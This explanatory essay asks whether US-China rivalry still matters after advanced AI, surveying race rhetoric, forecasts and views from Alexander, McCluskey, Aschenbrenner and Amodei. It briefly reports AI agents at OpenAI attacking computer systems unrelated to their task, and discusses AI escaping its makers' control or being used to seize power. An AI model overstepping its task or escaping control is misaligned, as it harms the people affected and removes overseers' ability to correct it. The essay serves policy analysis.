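# Whether national rivalries still matter after the arrival of advanced AI

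## What the question asks

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to change the world economy and warfare within years or at most decades. They disagree about what would then happen to competition between states, especially between the United States and China, which lead in the technology. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts the American share of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025, and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

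American politicians and executives usually describe this competition as a race that somebody wins. Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Innocent 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Companies have talked this way for years. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, marked Trump's second inauguration with a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the source of the last two examples, is largely a history of such appeals and of the contracts and lighter regulation that many of the people making them wanted. Their interest in those benefits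 is a reason to check the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

Nobody in these examples says what the winner gets. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?*, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in his essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity, and he grew rich, but his country gained no lasting dominance over others, and every developed country now has electric power. If AI is similar, whoever comes second can copy it and catch up. If AI is far more powerful than that and still does what its owners want, Alexander expects it to produce so much that dividing the proceeds would no longer seem worth a fight. When officials ask which country is winning, Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, answer that AI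 itself is winning.

### Competition, distribution and welfare

The question of whether national rivalries will "still matter" may be about whether states will keep competing by arming, spying and outbidding one another once advanced AI exists. It may instead be about whether the countries that are strong today will stay strong, or whether the outcome of the rivalry will affect how well people live.

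Answering any one of these questions settles little about the others. Rome and Carthage stopped competing in 146 BC because the Romans destroyed Carthage, an outcome that mattered immensely to the people who had lived there. Britain and France still compete for trade and influence, but which of them does better in a given year makes little difference to a household in Lyon. On Alexander's account, electricity did not change the balance of power. It still greatly improved life in every country that built a grid, regardless of which country had the first one.

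Trump's slogan is about distribution. It gives a reason to hurry only if an American victory would be good for people, or at least for Americans. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates these steps. A person can believe that some possible AI would let a superpower dominate the world, yet doubt that American domination would be good and, separately, that the United States could build such a system soon enough to justify the attempt.

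### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A company could have such a system prepare its tax accounts one week and design a factory the next, without help from a human specialist.

*Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including chemistry, programming and military planning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

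The dispute about national rivalry concerns superintelligence in the older, narrower sense of the word, which recent American official usage has confused. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the federal government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers any AI, including a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. Trump had announced the change in the same United Nations speech, as The Express Tribune's *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports, so his remark about winning superintelligence may mean only winning at AI. The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, and in December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*,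 found some agencies still writing "AI".

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on the economy and society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Machines that ran most of the world's farms and offices would be transformative even if they could not write a decent novel, but an AGI that its makers kept inside a laboratory would not be transformative yet. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the coming years, predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact within a decade than the industrial revolution. Its second author is the same Scott Alexander, which shows that someone can have doubts about races without doubting that AI will be transformative.

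An *intelligence explosion* is a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Suppose AI researchers make a year's progress in six months, and the better AI that results makes the next year's progress in three. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that rivals should care because, once each system's ability determines how soon its successor arrives, a small lead grows when it would normally shrink. Alexander describes an extreme case in which Americans go to bed six months behind China and wake up to find that China has starships, though he thought this unlikely.

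The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". A country that could disable all its rivals' weapons with little loss to itself would have one. Being much stronger is not enough. Mateusz points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to get what it wanted. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead over a nuclear-armed state is a disputed military question.

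In a *unipolar outcome*, a single state, group or AI can set the terms for everyone else, for instance by forbidding all other countries to train advanced AI and enforcing the ban. Historians call the 1990s unipolar in a weaker sense, since the United States could not dictate to China or Russia then. In a *multipolar outcome*, several powers remain and none can dominate the rest, as in the Cold War. Segal describes today's AI world as bipolar. He adds that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to build enough capacity of their own to depend less on the United States and China.

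An *aligned* AI does what some person or group wants, so the term is incomplete until we say who they are. An AI aligned to a dictator would help him find his critics. "Aligned to the United States" is still unclear, because the president, the courts, the public and the company that built the system may all want different things. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal recounts that the Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk. If the model had been a superintelligence, it would have mattered a great deal whether it obeyed the Pentagon or Anthropic.

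A *misaligned* AI pursues aims that none of its makers or users intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites a small real case in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Four views

Some people think it will matter little which country wins the AI race. They expect that AI will either spread to everyone, as electricity did, or create so much wealth that even a sole ruler would have no reason to keep others poor or afraid. Alexander thinks such a ruler would need only minimal decency, and that Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all have that much.

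Others hold that the first country to build superintelligence would turn a short lead in AI into a military and economic lead that nobody could close, and could then arrange the world as it liked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to spread this view with his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough (quoted in Amadori et al.).

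On another view, several states will keep competing, using advanced AI. Rivals will copy or steal what the leading state invents, nuclear weapons will still deter attacks, and the leader will grow richer and stronger but won't be able to command the others.

Others expect AI itself to take power from every country. They argue that nobody has a reliable method for controlling something much smarter than its makers, so a country that won the race to build such an AI would lose control of it.

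Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. The first two match the views that whoever builds advanced AI first decides the outcome and that AI takes over. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will do much of people's work without upsetting the order among states. This can lead to the view that several states will go on competing, though people who expect AI to be transformative can also hold that view. The three doctrines don't include Alexander's possibility of a real victory that hardly matters.

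| View | Is there a single winner? | Does the AI obey it? |
|---|---|---|
| It matters little which country wins | Perhaps, but little depends on it | Yes |
| The first country to build superintelligence decides the future | Yes | Yes |
| Several states go on competing | No | Each state's AI obeys that state, more or less |
| AI takes power from all states | No state wins; one AI or many may end up in charge | No |

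People who think the winner hardly matters can give the same pair of answers as people who think the winner decides everything, even though these two views sound the most opposed. They may agree about who ends up with the power but disagree about what the winner would want to do with it and how much would be left to quarrel over.

### Why the matter is pressing in December 2026

Forecasters now expect such systems within a few years, and some expect them within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written on November 10 for the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided that developers do not deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group member who expected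 the fastest progress had given only even odds of the automated researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest reason they changed their minds was an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. The group calculates that AI therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, so that a year's progress at the historical rate takes about seven months. Several of their calculations extrapolate from what Anthropic reports about its own work, so the agreement among them is weaker confirmation than it looks. But other forecasts are fairly close. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote in June that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if AI went on improving with computing power for another year or two. Segal, who is more cautious,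 accepts that superintelligence could come in three to five years if that trend holds, but stresses that it may not hold. Even on his dates, the governments now in office and their immediate successors will make most of the choices.

### Rivalry before the arrival

Even if Alexander is right and nobody in 2040 cares which country was ahead, the people running the race will have believed that it mattered. A government that thinks the winner takes everything has a reason to skip a safety test that would delay it by three months, and its rival has the same reason. If the test would have caught a misaligned system, both of them lose. The country that is behind may also prefer to attack while it still can. A crash program also gives a few officials and engineers great power at home, whatever happens abroad. Mateusz, who describes these dangers, adds that the belief behind the race may be false.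 In that case, AI gives neither side a decisive advantage, and two better-armed powers face each other much as the Americans and Soviets did.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Amodei accepts part of that reasoning. He says his slowdown would preserve the American lead, and although he also wants democracies to seek terms with authoritarian governments, he warns that verifying compliance would be hard. The American and Chinese governments have since begun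 to talk about AI, but for now the pace of work depends on what each fears from the other.

Talk of a race may also help cause one. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths toward general AI. An American sprint for world domination would give Beijing a reason to reconsider. Alexander would not take that risk, since he does not think the choice between Chinese, American and corporate rule is important enough to justify lowering humanity's chance of survival. Someone who shares his view of the outcome has more reason than most to worry about the race, because they would face its dangers before anyone won and would not think the prize worth them.

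## The case that it will matter little which country wins

Scott Alexander wrote *Most Technologies Aren't Races* in 2023 to rebut people who opposed any delay to AI because China might win. Many of them also said that AI was just another technology and that nobody needed to worry about losing control of it. Alexander thinks these views conflict, because coming second would be a disaster only if AI were so powerful that losing control of it was also a serious danger. He considers three possible futures and finds none in which most people should care much which country develops advanced AI first.

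### If AI is like electricity

In the mildest of these futures, AI is a technology like electricity, cars or computers. Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich from cars, but Toyota matters as much today as the companies they founded. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates grew rich from computers, but the center of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan. Such technologies improve gradually, so a country that is two years behind has a slightly worse version of the same thing. Alexander compares AI in this respect to the stealth bomber and contrasts both with the atomic bomb, which has no slightly worse version that destroys half a city.

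Chinese planners also seem to assume that having AI models a year or two better than a rival's doesn't change everything. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay, Alexander reports that they expect to need ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, they plan to accept models one or two years behind the American ones, use smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep the gap from widening, and put AI into factories, robots and drones faster than the Americans do.

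But the comparison with electricity holds only if countries that are behind catch up before anything irreversible happens. The United States dominated car manufacturing from the early 1900s to the 1960s, a period that included both world wars, and the German army still relied heavily on horses in the second. This history partly supports Alexander, because Benz was German and Germany, which lacked oil and factories, gained little from his inventing the car first. However, a country that was ahead in *using* cars did benefit when war came, and Alexander concedes that a lead in AI might decide a badly timed war.

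The industrial revolution is a harder case for him. Other countries did copy British steam engines, but most took decades to do so. In the meantime, British steamships helped to defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and knowing that China would eventually industrialize would have been little comfort to the Chinese officials of the time.

### If AI improves itself overnight

Alexander accepts that a race would have a real finishing line only if AI takes us to starships overnight, and he doubts that anyone would enjoy that victory. Engineers normally find the faults in one version of a system before they build the next, but in this case they would have no chance to debug anything between an AI slightly better than a person and one with godlike powers. Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects such a fast takeoff also expects it to end in catastrophe. If they are right,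 America and China will both lose, whichever of them builds the AI.

This conclusion assumes that the jump happens overnight and that the AI's makers cannot keep control through it. The second assumption is questionable even if the first is true. An AI that shared its makers' aims before the jump, and understood how AIs come to have aims, would try to make its successor share them too. The outcome would then depend on whether the makers had succeeded in giving the starting version their aims.

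Who builds the AI could also matter a good deal. Alexander says that if somebody worked out how to align AI, he would want them to win, though he would rather every developer adopted their method. That is a reason to favor the most careful developer, which could be in either country.

### If AI transforms the world and obeys its owner

In the remaining future, the one politicians have in mind when they talk about winning, AI produces thousands of years' worth of inventions in a few years and does what its owner wants. Alexander thinks this combination is unlikely, but he argues that even then the winner's nationality would matter little, because the motives behind today's quarrels would disappear.

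Alexander's main example is the camps in which China has held Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the west of the country. He says that Xi Jinping put them there because he feared they would revolt against Chinese rule. Alexander argues that nobody could revolt against a ruler with advanced AI, so the ruler would have no reason to build camps. He treats American worries the same way. Joe Biden could not overregulate small businesses if people simply asked an AI for what they wanted and no small businesses were left. Some disputes would remain, such as how many children people may have and who gets the nearest stars. Alexander is content to leave those to the Chinese legislature, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter.

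Studies of existing governments give some support to the point about fear. Ritter (2014), in *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression*, uses a mathematical model that assumes authorities repress people to stay in office. A later paper, *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment*, summarizes one of her main findings as that the more secure leaders feel, the less likely they are to use repression, and it attributes similar reasoning to several other scholars. But the leaders in such studies are secure only by ordinary standards. They still need soldiers who obey and citizens who pay taxes, and both can be reasons for restraint. Ritter also treats the start of repression and its severity separately, so a ruler who represses less often may not be less severe when he does.

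A ruler may also be secure without feeling secure. People who fear him hide their opinions, so the more he represses them, the less he knows about how many enemies he has. He may stay afraid long after the danger has passed. A superintelligent adviser could tell him the truth, but he would have to want to hear it, and he could just as easily order an AI that flatters him.

Rulers have also been cruel for reasons other than fear. Leopold II of Belgium was a tolerable king to the Belgians while his agents in the Congo killed and maimed people for rubber. The United States drove Native Americans off their land because settlers wanted it. Alexander can answer that a ruler with superintelligence would not need forced labor and would have plenty of land elsewhere. But that answer does not cover people who hurt others because they think it is right. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*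 concludes that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia." It lists the ten deadliest cases of deliberate mass killing since 1800 and counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight, including the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

The same authors surveyed 1,084 people in several countries about eternal punishment. Between 11 and 14 percent of those in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it, and gave consistent answers to two related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was 19 to 25 percent. Some people give outrageous answers to surveys for fun, which could explain why countries as different as Britain and Pakistan had similar figures. Requiring three consistent answers should have removed many of them, though the survey can't show what the rest would do if they had power over others. But the hopeful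 argument concerns one ruler or a handful, so even a small share of such people in the population is a worry.

Alexander's argument requires that the ruler not be a sadist, and he admits that this condition "is doing a lot of work." The condition is too weak, because a fanatic may hate hurting people and still do it out of duty. The ruler must be free of both cruelty and any conviction that would make him cruel, and he must stay that way for as long as he rules, which could be a very long time with advanced medicine.

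Alexander's later writing is hard to reconcile with this argument. In 2023 he argued that sufficiently powerful AI would make the winner matter less, but in his November 2025 essay he wrote that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. He said that people concerned with AI safety "actually want to win the race with China," because anyone who appreciates what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to let dictators have it. This is not a plain retraction, since he was accepting the idea of a race for the sake of discussion and linked to criticisms of it.

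### A takeoff that lasts months

The three futures leave out one that many forecasters now think likely, in which AI speeds up AI research over months and is reliable enough to use but not to trust completely. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, but that loop need not finish overnight. Alexander doubted the overnight version because AI developers are short of computing power, a shortage that could stretch the process over a year.

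Suppose that American laboratories are six months ahead when AI starts to make research go ten times faster. Their lead is then worth five years of progress at the old speed. Their AI can break into foreign computer networks and design weapons, though it does not always follow instructions. China will reach the same point six months later, which is fast compared with the spread of electricity but may be too late. Nobody has lost control of the AI yet. Neither government is rich or safe enough to relax, and each can see that the other may soon be able to disarm it, so the fears that Alexander expects to disappear would be at their strongest.

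In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, challenges supporters of the race to say what the United States could do with a lead of a year or two. It could try to wreck China's AI programs by hacking, bomb them, sell China the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth while China caught up. Branwen recalls that after 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. That might have preserved the American monopoly on them, but the United States was never going to do it.

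If the leading country were unwilling to use any of its forceful options, the comparison with electricity becomes plausible again. Rivals would get their own AI a year late, and the balance of power would change little. But if the leader were willing to use one of those options, or if its lead kept growing so that it had no need to hurry, it could matter enormously which country led.

### McCluskey's eight scenarios

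The blogger and investor Peter McCluskey reaches a conclusion close to Alexander's through a different argument. In *Beating China to ASI* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he assumes that each AI will be fully aligned to at least one person and that AI will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or somewhat more. He then considers a series of political outcomes and asks, for each, which country he would want to reach ASI first.

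McCluskey begins with a single person who uses a superintelligence to conquer the world. His possible rulers include Donald Trump, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and he thinks few of the people on his list would give way to voters if they didn't have to. But he argues that such a ruler would be too secure to gain much from hurting anyone and, with superhuman advice, would need only a little kindness to do a great deal of good. Which country he prefers therefore depends on which is better at keeping psychopaths out of power, and he has little confidence in either.

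Next he imagines a superintelligence that rules by itself for the good of some large group. He thinks an American project might be more likely to include all of humanity, or even all creatures that can feel, in that group. But it might also be less willing to compromise with outsiders, because American culture is more individualistic. He therefore has no clear preference about which country wins. He also has no preference if several projects produce equally capable systems, since being first would then bring no lasting advantage.

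Nick Bostrom has proposed letting investors all over the world buy shares in the company that builds AGI. If that company became something like a world government, its shareholders would rule. McCluskey thinks the Hong Kong stock exchange's rules are better than the American ones, but he trusts American courts more than Chinese courts, where he believes personal connections often decide the outcome. Chinese rules also mostly keep foreigners from getting voting power. He would rather have American investors in charge, partly because he is one, but he doesn't think this preference justifies a race.

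His last four scenarios concern what happens to democracy:

- AI-made attack ads and foreign manipulation might ruin elections. He would then weakly prefer China to be first, since its professional elite would be harder to manipulate.
- Elites might stop needing democracy. On one theory they gave ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes and revolution, and machines don't strike. Both countries would end up about equally authoritarian, and he gives America a slight edge for its culture.
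- Voters might take honest advice from AI and choose much better policies. China might do the same with only senior Communist Party members voting. He expects little difference between the results.
- Governments might carry on much as they are now. This is the main case in which he clearly wants America to be first, and he considers it the least likely of them all.

McCluskey derives only a minor preference for an American victory from these scenarios. Counting scenarios can't establish that conclusion, because one may be far more probable than the others, and he declines to say which are most likely. His conclusion depends largely on his low estimate for the last scenario, which could matter even if governments don't remain unchanged forever. If today's institutions last only until somebody has to instruct the first superintelligence, they may determine who gives the orders and whom the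 AI serves.

### Leaders and countries

McCluskey's most important claim comes from the scenario with a single ruler. He thinks leaders vary far more within each country than they do, on average, between the two. Deng Xiaoping, who led China through its market reforms, and Ronald Reagan both seem to him fairly free of psychopathy, while the present leaders of both countries do not reassure him. If he is right, we would learn little about the person in charge from knowing that America won.

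His evidence is a few impressions of famous men. The claim also holds only if the winner's character matters more than the political system around him. American presidents have differed greatly in character, but courts, Congress and elections have limited the effects of those differences. China differed so much under Mao and Deng partly because its leaders faced fewer such limits. The winner's nationality stops mattering only if superintelligence removes these limits in every country.

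*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that it will matter little which country develops superintelligence first, because the result will in effect be a world dictatorship either way. If the head of an American government AI program decided to seize power, his AI would defeat the army if the president sent it to stop him, and he could refuse if Congress ordered him to hand over the system. The essay allows that this might be avoided if progress is slow and AI is so widely spread that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the last one, or if the AI itself is built to protect people's rights.

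One reader of that essay objected that officials would probably hand over control, that the government would step in beforehand, and that Robert Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over the United States. This objection relies on habits of obedience, which are real and vary between countries. But Oppenheimer would have needed pilots, guards and engineers to join him, whereas an obedient superintelligence could do all their jobs.

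The AI researcher Wei Dai disputed McCluskey's view of the leaders themselves, pointing out under the post on the forum LessWrong that Deng had approved the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters. McCluskey replied that wanting to keep one's party in power is too common among politicians to be much evidence of psychopathy, and that Deng had allowed more freedom than self-interest could easily explain. Wei Dai thought self-interest explained most of it, since the Party needed economic growth to survive after the disasters under Mao.

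They also disagreed about what drives such people. McCluskey had written that communism, for all its faults, leads most of its followers to want a pleasant society. Wei Dai suggested that nearly everyone's real aim, often unconscious, is power and status, and that utopian ideals are a means of getting them. McCluskey pointed to the mostly peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union, whose leaders used less force than he had expected. Wei Dai agreed that this was fair but noted that other Communist governments had suppressed dissent more violently.

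If Wei Dai is right, some past rulers were mild because they needed things from their subjects at the time, and a ruler with superintelligence would need nothing from his. Status is also comparative, so AI cannot produce enough of it for everyone. A man who owned a galaxy might still want other people beneath him. He might win their admiration by being generous, which would suit them well enough, or he might enjoy making them kneel, and being perfectly secure would not determine which he chose.

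### Too strange to predict

Alexander and McCluskey both say that the future will surprise us. McCluskey notes that experts before the industrial revolution would not have foreseen mass democracy, nationalism or the welfare state. Alexander answers people who worry about camps or regulation after the arrival of superintelligence with "it will be weirder than that." But if we can't predict what a winner would do, we can't predict that all winners would do much the same. Our ignorance could leave us unsure whom to support, but it doesn't show that the choice is unimportant.

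As a hypothetical example, suppose the future is worth 100 under the better winner and 50 under the worse one, and there is a 60 percent chance that America would be the better one. An American victory is then worth 80 on average and a Chinese victory 70. If each country is equally likely to win, the expected value of the future is 75. Now suppose a reckless race would raise America's chance of winning to 70 percent but bring a 3 percent risk of human extinction. The expected value falls slightly, to 74.7, so the race is a bad bet even though the two possible futures are very different. For someone 90 percent sure that America would be the better winner, the same race would raise the expected value from 75 to 80.5, so they would want to race.

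## The case that the first country to build superintelligence decides the future

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate countries without it, and that if America and its allies lose the race, "we risk it all." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a similar view in September 2026, saying that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

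### What a lead would be worth

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 troops, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 troops. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

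If technology advances at ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. But a lead of three months equals only two and a half years, and armies that far apart have often fought on equal terms. Aschenbrenner's claim that months might be enough relies on a different argument, that in a fast intelligence explosion the leader's AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in those months. Before the leader had built a new army, that AI could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten the enemy's officials with small swarms of drones, or design new biological weapons.

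Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes even larger claims. In June 2026, he imagined a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", of whom 10 million would work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. A nation three years behind, he wrote, could be like medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. About five centuries separate those armies, so taken literally, the comparison implies that weapons would improve more than a hundred times faster than usual. Neither man presents his comparison as a measurement, but the difference between tenfold and a hundredfold shows how little anyone knows about the military advantage a year's lead would give.

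In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). By September he wanted to slow it down, but he had not changed his mind about China. He argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he wrote that if Chinese projects took the lead and managed to control their AI, they would be able "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. In November, he proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but still insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

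*2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May by his company, Anthropic, compares two futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. American AI is then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China has no models comparable to that year's best American ones until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic wants America to stay well ahead, but it expects less from a big lead than he does. It thinks democracies would write the rules for AI, deter attacks and have more leverage over Beijing. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

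Amodei and Anthropic have a great deal of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a $30 trillion market. The measures Anthropic recommends against China would also hurt the company's Chinese competitors.

### Six steps

To get from a better AI to a settled future, six things have to be true:

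1. The country that is ahead stays ahead while AI is improving itself.
2. Its AI obeys the people who built it.
3. Its government controls those people.
4. Its lead in AI becomes military and economic dominance.
5. It uses that dominance to set terms for everyone else.
6. The resulting order lasts.

Someone can find each of the six steps convincing and still be wrong to expect the conclusion, because all six have to hold. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is about 26 percent. Even at 90 percent a step, it is only about 53 percent.

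A 26 percent chance of a permanent world order would still be an excellent reason to care who is ahead. The race can also still matter if a step fails. If the AI disobeys, every country may lose. If the government cannot control the developer, a company may decide the future instead. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an early example of how hard that control can be. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons software by September 1, and that within a month the contractors heard they could ignore the order for now. Officials at the National Security Agency had argued that they needed the company's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems.

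The 26 percent figure also assumes that the steps are independent, but nearly all of them depend on how quickly AI improves and how powerful it becomes. A very fast intelligence explosion makes it more likely that the lead survives, that it turns into dominance and that rivals never recover. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which every step is 95 percent likely and one in which every step is 65 percent likely. The average for each step is still 80 percent, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 41 percent.

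Staying ahead conflicts with making the AI obey, because a country that stops to test its AI uses up its lead. Aschenbrenner would like America to be able to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which is possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. Anthropic says America now leads by "at least several months". Amodei's speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a rule would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. If China did not wait too, that would use up most of a six-month lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so America could not do it alone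 and stay ahead.

### Keeping the lead

Chips are the main reason to expect the lead to grow. With more of them, a company can run more experiments and find better methods. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter chip controls would leave America with about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI companies.

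Theft could erase much of the leading country's advantage. Aschenbrenner warned that China might steal a finished AI researcher, start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took less care than the Americans, overtake them. A lead in chips would still help, since a country with eleven times as many could run about eleven times as many copies of the same AI. But Amodei says in a footnote that withholding chips can delay China by a few years at most, because it will learn to make its own. His argument therefore depends on powerful AI arriving within those years, as he expects. If it took until 2040, today's lead in chips might no longer matter.

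A country that is behind might also attack. Aschenbrenner expects that it would be strongly tempted to disable the leader's data centers before the leader has missile defenses or drones good enough to make its advantage permanent. Bauschard cites an FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

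### From a better model to domination

The most common objection to Amodei is that he never shows how a small lead in AI turns into domination. Bauschard says that even with a model that does well on tests, people still have to find the minerals for drones, make the parts, run the factories, train the units and get everything to the battlefield. America might have the AI that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories and vehicles. He thinks what matters is a specific gap in what each side can do to the other, such as an ability to break into American weapons systems that American AI cannot defend.

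Anthropic's second scenario supports him. In it, Chinese models are slightly worse than American ones, but China puts them to use faster, and the balance of power shifts in China's favor.

Amodei's best argument is his reply to people who expect countermeasures to work. He argues that a country can fight drones with drones and hackers with better defenses only if its AI is about as good as the attacker's. Otherwise the attacker will outthink and outproduce it. In an intelligence explosion, the gap may widen even as the weaker side tries to close it. Aschenbrenner argues that once robots can do physical work, they can build more robot factories, and the leader can have millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. On this account, a small lead matters because it grows, first in AI and then in industry.

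The reply is strongest for hacking, which needs no mines or assembly lines. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that the National Security Agency wanted to keep. Firefox's developers then fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. But an American company built it first, and the balance of power between the two countries has not visibly changed in the eight months since. A lead of several months with AI as good as it was in April is evidently not enough for domination, so the argument works only if the lead is longer or the AI is much better.

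Amodei's example of drones suggests that a lead in AI would help China more than the United States, because China already makes most of the world's small drones. With a twelve-month lead, China could have a new army, while the United States with the same lead might have excellent blueprints and nowhere to build them. Both men think such an army might be able to overcome nuclear weapons.

### Using the lead

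Aschenbrenner wants America to get so far ahead that China can see it has lost, and then to offer China a deal rather than conquer anyone. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the most dangerous technology. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that other countries would want to join and would be worse off outside. Gwern Branwen doubts that America would ever use a lead to bomb or sabotage its rival. Both plans partly answer this doubt, because a threat that everyone believes may never have to be carried out.

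But the deal is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's reason for racing, which is his fear that superintelligence could make the Chinese Communist Party's rule permanent. If the benefits that America shared included AI good enough to run a police force, a promise of non-interference would let the Party secure permanent rule over 1.4 billion people. Amodei warns that even if several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others, each could repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. To prevent this, the winner would have to keep its best AI from the losers or interfere in how they govern, and either would give them less reason to accept the deal.

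### How a regime could become permanent

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fight for a dictator. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides, and a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu within days. Aschenbrenner expects that one leader could have complete control of perfectly obedient robotic soldiers and police, and so would not need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Amodei makes a similar point about everyone else who carries out a dictator's orders, since people often have limits on how cruel they will be.

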